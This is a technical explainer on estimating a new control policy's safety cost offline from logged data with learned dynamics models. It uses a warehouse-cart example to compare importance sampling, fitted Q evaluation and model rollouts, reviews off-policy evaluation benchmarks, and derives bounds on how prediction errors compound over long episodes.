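# Estimating a New Policy's Safety Cost Offline with a Learned Dynamics Model

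## What is being estimated, and from what?

Off-policy evaluation predicts how a new decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different rule. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with repeated decisions about a system that changes in response to them, such as a car in traffic or a patient whose dose a doctor adjusts every few hours. When performance is measured by harm, such as collisions or deaths, the task is to estimate the new rule's safety cost before anyone uses it. One way is to fit a model of the system to the records, run the new rule in the model, and count the simulated harm.

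A warehouse cart illustrates the parts of the problem. The cart makes 50 approaches to the edge of a loading dock in a shift. Its position is measured in metres from a painted line towards the edge. Stopping past 1.0 m is a violation and ends the shift. Violations are acceptable in at most 1% of shifts. So far a human operator has driven the cart, aiming to stop at 0.5 m. An engineer now proposes an automatic controller that aims for 0.8 m, closer to the trucks. The warehouse has plenty of records of the operator's shifts but none of the controller's.

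### States, actions and costs

Each approach is one step, and each shift is one episode. An episode has $T$ steps, where $T$ is called the horizon and is 50 here. The state $s_t$ describes the system at step $t$, which for the cart includes its load, the wear on its brakes, and where it last stopped. The action $a_t$ is the choice made at that step, here the point to aim for. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes how the system responds to an action, which for the cart mostly means where it stops.

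The operator is the behavior policy, the one whose actions produced the logged data: a fixed record of states, actions, costs and next states. The controller is the candidate policy. (Papers often call it the target policy or evaluation policy.)

The per-step cost $c_t$ puts a number on the harm in step $t$. For the cart it is 1 if the stop is past 1.0 m and 0 otherwise. The safety cost of a policy is the expected total over an episode, and the policy is acceptable if that total stays within the cost budget $B$:

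$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le B.$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Discounting is standard for rewards but often odd for harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation on the last of the 50 approaches would count 0.61 times as much as one on the first, even if the cart went equally far over the line. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward in its problem statement but not the safety cost. The same paper points out that a policy can meet a budget on expected total cost and still take isolated unsafe actions.

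There are two reasons to keep the cost separate instead of subtracting a large penalty from the reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode, where the reward is the plant's yield. It seems wrong to mix a penalty for explosions into that figure when lives are at stake. A penalty would also push a policy away from explosions, but we still wouldn't know how probable an explosion is.

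### An expected total or a probability

The warehouse's budget limits the share of shifts with a violation, which is a probability rather than a total. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many safety requirements in robotics naturally take this form, for instance a cap on the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode, and that such a cap is not equivalent to a cap on expected cumulative cost.

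The expected number of violations and the probability of any violation can differ if violations do not end the shift. Suppose one policy has a single violation in one shift out of 100, and another has ten violations in one shift out of 1,000. Both average 0.01 violations per shift, but the chance of a shift with any violation is 1% for the first and 0.1% for the second. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this inequality as a way to replace a hard probability constraint with an easier additive one. The replacement is cautious because it never accepts a policy that breaks the probability limit, though it can reject one that meets it.

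When a violation ends the episode, the two quantities coincide. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this in a few lines. Charge a cost of 1 once, when the episode ends in an error state, and set $\gamma = 1$. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and the mean of a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So

$$J_c(\pi) = P_\pi(\text{the episode ends in a violation}).$$

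The cart is a case of this kind, with a budget of $B = 0.01$. If the shift's 50 approaches are independent and each has probability $q$ of a violation, the shift's safety cost is $1 - (1-q)^{50}$. Keeping that under 1% requires $q$ below about 0.0002, or one violation in 5,000 approaches.

### Why the operator's record is not enough

Letting the controller drive would measure its safety cost directly, but Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that running an untested policy may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. If the controller is unsafe, the trial would cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. Small safety budgets also require long trials. To rule out a violation rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the warehouse would need about 300 shifts without a violation, since $0.99^{300}$ is roughly 0.05.

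The next idea is to look up the average cost in the logs. That number is the operator's safety cost, and it may be a very good estimate of it. To see how it relates to the controller's, write out the probability of an episode, as Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, do:

$$P_\pi(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_T) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

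where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Replacing the operator with the controller changes the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and nothing else. The shared factors are the reason old records are of any use. But the changed factors multiply over the whole episode, and they also alter which states come up later. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, contrast this with an ordinary classifier, where one can check a constraint by passing the stored examples through it. A stored next state is a consequence of the old policy's action, so checking a constraint on a new policy is itself a problem of off-policy evaluation.

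The operator's log can be free of violations whether or not the controller would stay within the safety budget. Suppose the cart's stops are normally distributed around the aim, with the same spread wherever the aim is. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the controller violates in about 0.16% of shifts, well inside the budget. With 10 cm, it violates in about 68%. The operator leaves half a metre to spare, so his average logged cost is zero in both cases; even at 10 cm, he would see a violation in only about one shift in 70,000. The two cases differ in the scatter of the stops, which is visible in the logged next states but not in the logged costs.

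### Three ways to use the logged data

One can reweight the logged episodes. This is importance sampling: each logged episode counts in proportion to how much more probable its actions are under the candidate policy $\pi$ than under the behavior policy $\pi_b$. The weight is

$$\rho = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of $\rho$ times the episode's total cost. It needs no model of the cart. If the probabilities $\pi_b$ are known and cover whatever the candidate might do, it is also unbiased, meaning right on average. The trouble is variance, which Jiang and Li say easily grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose the operator happened to aim for 0.8 m on one approach in 20. Each such approach multiplies the weight by 20, and any other aim sets it to zero. A full logged shift of 50 approaches then counts only if he aimed for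 0.8 m every time, which has a probability of about $10^{-65}$. And if he never aimed for 0.8 m, there is nothing to reweight.

A human operator doesn't write down the probabilities $\pi_b$, so reweighting needs an estimate of them. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports estimates from four methods, including reweighting and model rollouts. For the reweighting, the researchers first trained a model to imitate the behavior policy and mixed in a small share of uniformly random actions. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that poor estimates of the behavior policy can make reweighting less accurate than simple regression.

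Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues proposed, avoids the weights. It fits a cost-to-go function $Q(s,a)$: the expected remaining cost if the system is in state $s$, takes action $a$ now and follows the candidate policy from then on. Start with $Q_0 = 0$. For every logged transition compute the target

$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the logged next state and $\pi(s')$ the action that the candidate would take there. Fit $Q_k$ to these targets by regression, and repeat. For the cart, with $\gamma = 1$ and a cost-to-go of zero once the shift is over, $Q_1$ approximates the chance of a violation on this approach, $Q_2$ the chance over this approach and the next, and after 50 rounds the function covers a whole shift. The output is a single number for each state and action, with no simulated shift behind it.

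The remaining option is to learn the system itself. Voloshin and colleagues describe the usual version, which fits the transitions, the reward and the condition that ends an episode to the historical data. For safety, the per-step cost replaces the reward. The candidate policy then acts in simulated episodes, called rollouts, and the estimate is the average cost over many rollouts. Hybrids, such as Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator, use reweighted data to correct a regression or a model.

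Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was consistently best. They also questioned the common belief that a learned model is the natural choice among regression methods, and the ones they recommended, including fitted Q evaluation, were not model-based in this sense. In a later study by Zhang and colleagues on nine simulated control tasks, however, one kind of learned model had the best median score on all three accuracy measures. It predicts the parts of the next state one after another, each conditional on those before it. An ordinary neural-network model did worse than fitted Q evaluation, so performance seems to depend heavily on the quality of the particular model. Both comparisons concerned expected reward, and neither tested rare violations.

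### What a learned model offers and what it assumes

The most distinctive benefit of a learned model is that it produces whole trajectories. An engineer can look at the load, the brakes and the approaches in each simulated shift that ended past 1.0 m, then judge whether a real cart could behave like that. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) stresses the same advantage for models that generate video, where a person can watch the robot fail. Neither the learned model nor fitted Q evaluation needs a record of the behavior policy's action probabilities. But one learned model can evaluate many policies, whereas fitted Q evaluation requires a new fit for each. If the engineer proposes a controller that aims for 0.7 m, the warehouse can run new rollouts in the existing model. *Combining parametric and nonparametric models for off-policy evaluation* (Gottesman,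 Liu and colleagues) also notes that models tend to do better than importance sampling when data is limited, because importance sampling needs so much data to reduce its variance.

The method makes strong assumptions. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, so that earlier history adds no information (the Markov property). If the cart takes longer to stop on a wet floor but the logs don't record floor conditions, the model can only learn a blend of the cart's wet-floor and dry-floor behavior. The system must also respond after deployment as it did when the logs were collected, an assumption that new brake pads would violate.

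The model must be flexible enough to represent the true dynamics but simple enough to learn from the available data. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that in high-dimensional settings, modelling the transitions can be more complex than estimating the value function directly.

The estimate also depends on coverage, meaning how well the logged data represent the states and actions that the candidate policy would reach. Jiang and Li cite theory showing that regression estimators have low variance and negligible bias when the state representation is exact and every state-action pair appears often enough. Real problems rarely come close to these conditions, since many pairs never appear in the data. Safety data also lack unsafe samples in particular, because people who run dangerous equipment try to avoid accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies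 Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) starts from logs in which these samples are scarce or absent.

Where pairs are missing, the model must generalize from those it has, and if its form is wrong for the task, the estimate is biased. Jiang and Li warn that this bias is in general hard to quantify from the data, and they think it makes regression-based estimates less credible. The cart's logs are full of stops around 0.5 m, and the model extrapolates from those to predict what happens with an aim of 0.8 m. If the extrapolation is wrong, a million rollouts will give the wrong safety cost with a very small standard error.

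## How does a learned model produce a cost estimate?

The rollout loop that turns a learned model into a cost estimate takes about ten lines of pseudocode, and most of the difficulty is in fitting the model.

### From logged data to an average

Fitting starts by cutting the logged episodes into single transitions $(s, a, c, s')$. A neural network receives the state and action and outputs a probability distribution over what comes next. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the logged outcomes become as probable as possible, which means minimizing

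$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a,c,s')} \log p_\theta(s', c \mid s, a).$$

For the cart, the inputs are the load, the brake wear, the last stop and the aim, and the output is mainly a distribution of stopping points. The cost can be one more output of the network, just as Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as an extra dimension of the state. Where a known rule fixes the cost, as the 1.0 m limit does for the cart, the engineer can simply write the rule down. (Learning costs and endings from logs that rarely contain a violation is a harder problem.)

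The fitted model, written $\hat p$, then goes into this loop:

```
for i = 1 to n:
    s = an initial state from the logged data
    C[i] = 0
    for t = 0 to T-1:
        a = action drawn from the candidate policy at s
        s_next, c, ended = outcome drawn from the model at (s, a)
        C[i] = C[i] + gamma^t * c
        if ended: stop this rollout
        s = s_next
estimate = (C[1] + ... + C[n]) / n
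```

As a formula, with $T_i \le T$ the length of rollout $i$ and $\hat c_t^{(i)}$ its simulated cost at step $t$,

$$\hat J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c_t^{(i)}.$$

A rollout for the cart begins with the load and brake wear from the start of a logged shift. The controller aims for 0.8 m, and the model draws a stopping point, say 0.83 m, and slightly more worn brakes. Those values become the state for the second approach, and the process repeats for up to 50 approaches. Only the initial state comes directly from the logs. Every later input to the model is partly its own output, so small errors can grow over an episode.

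The cost estimate also depends on the states from which the rollouts start. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, start one rollout from each initial state in the logged data, or roughly 1,000 rollouts per policy. This assumes that the candidate policy's episodes will begin the way the behavior policy's did. If the warehouse plans to give the controller only the heavy loads, the logged starting states won't match the ones it will face.

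The pseudocode from Zhang and colleagues and from Yin and colleagues runs every rollout for a fixed number of steps, so the line that ends a rollout after a crash is an addition to the published loops. Yin and colleagues also simulate 2,000 steps with a discount of 0.995, which gives an event at step 1,000 0.7% of the weight of an event at the start. The estimate therefore mostly describes the first few hundred steps. That may be fine for running speed, but a late crash would barely change an estimate of safety cost.

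### Sampling error and model bias

The average over $n$ rollouts differs from the true safety cost for two separate reasons. Write $J_{\hat p}(\pi)$ for the cost that the candidate policy would have in the model if the computer could run infinitely many rollouts. For a given fitted model, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat J_c - J_c)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \big(J_{\hat p}(\pi) - J_c(\pi)\big)^2,$$

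where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total cost from one rollout to the next. The first term is sampling error. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves its square root, the standard error, which the simulation itself can report. The second term is the square of the model bias. It does not contain $n$, and nothing inside the simulation measures it.

Suppose the cart's stopping positions have a standard deviation of 5 cm around 0.5 m, where the operator aims, but 6 cm around 0.8 m, because a smooth steel plate covers the floor near the edge. A model that has learned 5 cm everywhere estimates that the controller will cause a violation in 0.16% of shifts, but the true figure is 2.1%, twice the budget. Increasing the number of rollouts from 1,000 to a million reduces the standard error from about 0.13 percentage points to 0.004, but the estimate converges to 0.16% rather than 2.1%.

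Part of the model bias would shrink with more logged data, because a network fitted to few transitions partly fits chance patterns in them. Another part comes from the form of the model or from regions the logs never reach, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. In practice it's difficult to tell how large each part is. Training the network again from a different random start is an easy but weak test for the first part, because the runs can agree closely and still give a wrong estimate. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the average absolute error was 1,059 points of return (total discounted reward), while the spread of that error across three training runs was only 7.

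### The main design choices

A deterministic model outputs a single next state, usually close to the average. For the cart, it would put every stop at about 0.8 m and predict no violations, however widely the true stops were scattered. A probabilistic model outputs a distribution, and the rollout draws the next state from it. The standard choice is a normal distribution, for which the network predicts a mean and a variance. Yin and colleagues instead divide the range of each variable into bins and predict a probability for each bin, so the distribution can take any shape. However, the bins cover only the range between the smallest and largest values in the training data, which the researchers list as a limitation. This would be a serious limitation for a safety estimate, because if the farthest stop in the cart's data were at 0.75 m, the model could never simulate a stop past 1.0 m.

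Many researchers fit several networks rather than one. In their version of this common baseline, Yin and colleagues train seven networks on resampled data, keep the five that do best on held-out transitions, and pick one of these at random to make a prediction. An ensemble like this averages out some of the random error in a single fit. Zhang and colleagues saw some improvement when they combined their four best models. But an ensemble can't remove a mistake that all its members share, and networks of the same design fitted to the same logs will share many.

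The remaining choice concerns how the parts of the next state relate to one another. The usual network, which Zhang and colleagues call feedforward, predicts all of them at once and treats them as independent given the current state and action:

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i} \hat p(s'_i \mid s,a).$$

The kind of model that did best in their study is autoregressive: each prediction takes the earlier ones as input.

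$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i} \hat p(s'_i \mid s,a,s'_1,\ldots,s'_{i-1}).$$

A model that treats motions as independent can misestimate the probability of harm that depends on a combination of them. Suppose the cart hits a patch of oil on a random 10% of approaches, and each time it both overshoots and swings sideways. If a wheel drops off the ramp only when both happen, the true probability is 10% per approach. A model that has learned each motion perfectly but treats them as independent would predict 1%. It would still predict 1% if each motion were just as frequent but the two never happened together, when the true probability would be zero.

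Autoregressive prediction is slower because it needs one pass through the network for each state variable and another for the reward. For a humanoid robot with 67 state variables, that is 68 passes per simulated step.

Zhang and colleagues studied nine control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. For each task, they held back 20% of the transitions, trained 48 feedforward and 48 autoregressive models with different settings on the rest, and kept the model of each kind that gave the held-back transitions the highest probability. The autoregressive models did better on this measure in every task, and small ones did better than large feedforward ones, so model size doesn't explain the result.

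They also tested whether models that score better on held-back transitions evaluate policies better. On four tasks, they ran all 96 models and compared each model's estimates with the policies' true returns. The models with the best scores generally evaluated policies well, but among models with poor scores, the score was a weak predictor of evaluation quality. The held-back score is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad models, at least when the candidate policies behave much like the data, as they did here.

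### What the benchmarks found

Benchmarks check an estimate by running the policy in the real environment, which is harmless when that environment is itself a simulator. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Their benchmark, known as DOPE, supplies logged data and between 10 and 96 policies for each task, and takes the average over at least 1,000 real episodes as a policy's true value. It scores an evaluation method in three ways. With $V_i$ the true value of policy $i$ and $\hat V_i$ the estimate:

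- Absolute error is $|V_i - \hat V_i|$, averaged over the policies.
- Rank correlation is the correlation between the policies' order by estimate and their order by true value. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other.
- Regret@$k$ is the value lost by choosing on the estimates: the true value of the best policy overall, minus that of the best policy among the $k$ with the highest estimates. Researchers usually divide it by the gap between the best and worst policies.

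Zhang and colleagues used the same protocol, and several people worked on both papers. The model-based results in the two are identical, so they count as one experiment. These are the medians over the nine tasks, where the policies' returns lie roughly between 0 and 180:

| Method | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
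| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, squared error | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Feedforward model | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 |

The change from feedforward to autoregressive prediction cut the median error by two thirds, but the autoregressive model still did badly on a task in which a robot arm inserts a ball. Its rank correlation there was −0.33, so it tended to rank the better policies lower, and its regret@5 was 0.85. Fu and colleagues found that the autoregressive model gave all the policies similar values when it did worse than fitted Q evaluation, while fitted Q evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies when it did worse than the model. If the autoregressive model's failure carried over to safety costs, safe and dangerous controllers would receive about the same estimate.

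These results also come from the easy half of DOPE. The data for the nine tasks came from agents that were still learning, so it covered good and bad behavior, and the researchers trained the candidate policies on the same data. The other half of the benchmark uses narrower data and policies trained elsewhere, which is closer to the warehouse's situation. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 in the easy half and 0.25 in the hard half, where they ran no model-based estimates.

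In the earlier comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, the model-based estimate was sometimes among the worst of the regression methods. It did well when data was plentiful and the states were few enough to list in a table, but badly when a neural network had to learn the dynamics of a complex task, such as driving from pixel images alone. They argue that fitting the transitions is more prone to small errors than fitting the cost-to-go directly, and that these errors compound over long episodes. On Enduro, a racing game with episodes of 1,000 steps, no regression method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged returns, which assumes the new policy will do as well as the old one. All their tasks had a finite set of actions, so the study doesn't directly contradict the later results on continuous control. The difference may not be due to autoregressive models alone, since the tasks, networks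 and data also changed.

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested learned models on the harder half of DOPE. They were concerned that logs from a single purposeful policy can mislead a model. On a food-delivery platform, human planners had raised couriers' allowances in the hours when couriers were scarce. An ordinary model fitted these logs well but got cause and effect backwards, predicting that higher allowances would reduce the supply of couriers.

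GALILEO trains additional networks to tell simulated transitions from logged ones, and gives more weight to the logged transitions where the simulation looks unrealistic. On HalfCheetah, ordinary training had slightly lower error than GALILEO on the training data but higher error on data from other policies, and that higher error rose as training went on. Testing on held-back transitions from the original logs might not reveal this problem, because those transitions also come from the old policy.

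To test policy evaluation, Chen and colleagues trained GALILEO on data from one mediocre policy in each of three tasks (HalfCheetah and two other simulated walking or hopping robots) and used it to evaluate ten unseen policies from DOPE. Averaged over the tasks, it had a rank correlation of 0.44, a regret@1 of 0.09 and an absolute error of 0.37 (as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies). GALILEO beat all five other methods in the table, but none was an ordinary learned model, so the table doesn't show how much the special training contributed.

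Yin and colleagues fill that gap by comparing several learned models on the same three robots, with five sets of logged data for each robot. They train their own model, TrajWorld, first on over a million trajectories from 80 other environments and then on the logs of the task being evaluated. It had the best average absolute error and rank correlation, but not the best regret@1. Prior training made the ordinary ensemble worse, however. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) proposes an evaluation method based on diffusion models and includes two model-based estimators among its baselines. It uses similar measures, namely a squared-error score, rank correlation and regret@1.

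### Why a good ranking does not show that a budget is met

Rank correlation and regret are suited to picking the best of several policies, but for the warehouse, the question is whether one controller's safety cost is below 1%. Suppose a model estimates every controller's cost at a fifth of its true value. Four controllers with true violation probabilities of 0.5%, 2%, 4% and 8% then receive estimates of 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%. The rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the regret is zero, yet two of the three controllers with estimates within the 1% budget have true costs above it.

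The benchmark results show such gaps. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, TrajWorld ranked the policies almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, even though its average error was 1,059. On the same data, fitted Q evaluation had a smaller error of 938 in Fu and colleagues' results, but its rank correlation was −0.11. TrajWorld is clearly the better method here for choosing a policy, though neither method is accurate enough for checking a budget.

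GALILEO's results show the same split. A regret of 0.09 means the chosen policy was nearly the best available, but an average error of 0.37 would be far too large for a budget check. If controllers' violation probabilities ranged from 0% to 10%, that error would amount to 3.7 percentage points, against a budget of 1%.

A safety benchmark should report signed errors, because absolute error hides whether a method overestimates or underestimates the safety cost. Overestimating it by two points may keep a good controller out of use, whereas underestimating it by two points may put someone in hospital. The benchmark should also report how often a method accepts a policy that is over the budget. If every candidate's true cost is far below the budget, the model can rank them in the wrong order without causing a wrong decision.

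All of these comparisons scored predictions of reward. In tasks like running, the robot receives reward at nearly every step, so a model can be slightly wrong at each step and still get the total about right. But a violation is rare and all-or-nothing, and its probability depends on the tails of the predicted distribution. The nearest equivalent in DOPE is a task with sparse reward, such as a maze that gives reward only when the robot reaches the goal. Fu and colleagues ran no learned models on the half of the benchmark that contains all the tasks they label as sparse, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues included the sparse tasks in their evaluations.

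## How do small prediction errors grow over a long episode?

In a rollout, an error on the third of the cart's 50 approaches can affect all the later ones. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is the standard bound on the resulting error in a policy's estimated cost. The bound depends on the one-step error and the horizon.

The lemma usually measures one-step error by total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any set of next states. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In what follows, $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation over all states and actions. (Many papers use the $L_1$ distance, which is twice as large.)

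### The simulation lemma for cost

Imagine a shift whose first $k$ approaches happen in the real warehouse and the rest in the model. With $k=0$ the whole shift is simulated, and with $k=50$ it is all real. Raising $k$ by one changes where a single approach takes place, so the total error is a sum of single-step differences:

$$J_{\hat p}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\hat C_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

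The expectation runs over the states and actions that the candidate policy reaches in the real system. $\hat C_{t+1}(s')$ is the cost of arriving in $s'$ plus the cost that the model predicts for the remaining steps. Replacing $p$ with $\hat p$ in one step can change the average of $\hat C_{t+1}$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times its largest possible value. If $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible total cost of an episode, then

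$$|J_{\hat p}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)|\le T\,\varepsilon\,C_{\max}.$$

When a violation ends the episode, $C_{\max}=1$, and the error in the violation probability is at most $T\varepsilon$. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives the same bound for any outcome scored between 0 and 1, plus a term for error in scoring the final state. This term is added only once, regardless of episode length.

For the cart, with 50 steps and a budget of 1%, the bound is smaller than the budget only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0002. If the stops scatter with a standard deviation of 5 cm and the model has everything right except their average, its average must be within 0.025 mm of the true one. Estimating the average with a standard error that small would take about four million approaches, or 80,000 shifts.

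The bound is also very pessimistic. The model from the previous section learned a spread of 5 cm when the true spread near the edge was 6 cm. The total variation between those two distributions is 0.088, so the bound over 50 approaches is 4.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The actual error was about 2 percentage points. In the exact sum, each approach has a true violation probability of 0.043% and a simulated one of 0.003%, and 50 times that gap is 2 points. The bound is much larger because nearly all of the 0.088 comes from harmless stops around the aim.

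### Linear or quadratic growth

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the error as linear in the horizon. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as quadratic. The disagreement is only about units. With discount $\gamma$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and so is the largest possible total cost. The classical bound for errors in the dynamics is

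$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,C_{\max},\qquad C_{\max}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the bound in the form on the right, with the largest total as a separate factor. As a share of that total, the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the total also grows in proportion to the horizon, the bound grows quadratically in absolute terms. For example, if the cart could commit a violation on every approach and continue, doubling the length of the shift would quadruple the bound on the number of violations. If a violation ends the shift, the largest total stays at 1, so doubling the length only doubles the bound.

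Luo and colleagues say that some training methods use rollouts of fewer than 10 steps because of the quadratic growth. Short rollouts help in training, where an algorithm can start many of them from logged states. They don't help the warehouse much, since the safety cost of a shift depends on all 50 approaches.

The maximum error over all states and actions also can't be measured from logged data. Held-back transitions give an average error over the states that the behavior policy visited. Jiang's version of the lemma needs only an average, but over the states that the candidate policy would visit. If the candidate reaches some states ten times as often as the behavior policy did, its average error can be up to ten times the logged one. Luo and colleagues present a version that starts from the error on logged data and adds a penalty for the difference between the two policies. With $\gamma=0.99$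 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01 between the policies, the penalty alone is about 2,800, when the largest possible total is 100. The divergence is infinite if the candidate aims at 0.8 m and the operator never did.

### The tight version

Even when $\varepsilon$ is known, the classical bound is looser than it has to be. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound on the error is 99 and the largest possible total cost is 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

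A coupling argument does better. Run the real system and the model side by side, and draw their random outcomes jointly so that the two agree as often as possible. If they are in the same state now, they will still agree after the next step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The probability that they have stayed together for $t$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Until they separate, their costs are the same. Afterwards, the costs differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference in total cost is then at most

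$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}=100-50.25=49.75.$$

The classical bound is what remains if $t\varepsilon$ replaces $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ in this sum. After 200 steps, $t\varepsilon$ is a "probability" of 2.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive this formula and show that no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Their example has two states. Put in terms of cost, the real system stays forever in a state that costs 1 per step, while the model moves it to a free state with probability 0.01 per step and never brings it back. The true cost is 100 and the estimate is 50.25, an error exactly as large as the bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that progress has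 to come from how people train simulators rather than from sharper analysis.

The tighter coupling bound makes little difference for a small safety budget. Over 50 steps with $\varepsilon=0.0002$, the simple bound on the violation probability is 1% and the coupling bound is 0.995%. The bounds differ substantially only when the errors are already far too large. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the simple bound is 100% and the coupling bound is 64%.

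### When errors shrink, add up or explode

Total variation doesn't account for how far apart outcomes are. If the cart stops at 0.80 m and a deterministic model predicts 0.81 m, the total variation is 1, just as it would be for a prediction of 5 m. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic predictions, it is the distance between them.

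Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step error in this sense, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. After each step, the gap between the simulated and the real state is at most $K$ times the old gap plus a new error $\Delta$. Starting from no gap, the error after $n$ steps is at most

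$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\cdots+K^{n-1}).$$

With a one-step error of 1 mm, this gives:

| $K$ | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | levels off at 10 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm | linear |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1,164 mm | exponential |

All three patterns could occur in the cart. An error in the last stopping point mostly fades, because the controller aims again each time. Errors in brake wear add up. If worn brakes wear faster, a small error in the wear grows even without new errors. After 10 steps the three bounds are still fairly close, so a short test might not show which pattern a system follows.

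Asadi and colleagues prove the bound for a fixed sequence of actions, and it is tight for linear deterministic models. But a candidate policy reacts to the state, so an error in the state also changes the next action. To account for this, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, replace $K$ with $K(1+L_\pi)$, where $L_\pi$ is the largest factor by which the policy turns a difference in state into a difference in action. The resulting bound can be far too pessimistic, because it treats every reaction as if it made the error worse. For example, suppose the next position is the current position plus the action, and the controller always moves halfway back to the line. Each step halves the gap between the predicted and true positions, so new errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 2 mm. But $K=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so the bound multiplies the gap by 1.5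 at each step and exceeds 1,000 km after 50 steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a single factor for the policy and model together, which can in principle account for such corrections.

Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data collection and the training of the model, using simulated and real-world data. They found that the system's underlying dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of long-range errors. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, tested models of networks in which each node's state affects its neighbors. They estimated worst-case growth factors between about 9 and 225 per step, yet the typical error hardly grew between steps 4 and 32. Some rollouts did diverge, but the growth factor was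 a poor predictor of which ones. Rollouts diverged for all three random seeds on one type of network with a factor of 24, but for none on the type with a factor of 225.

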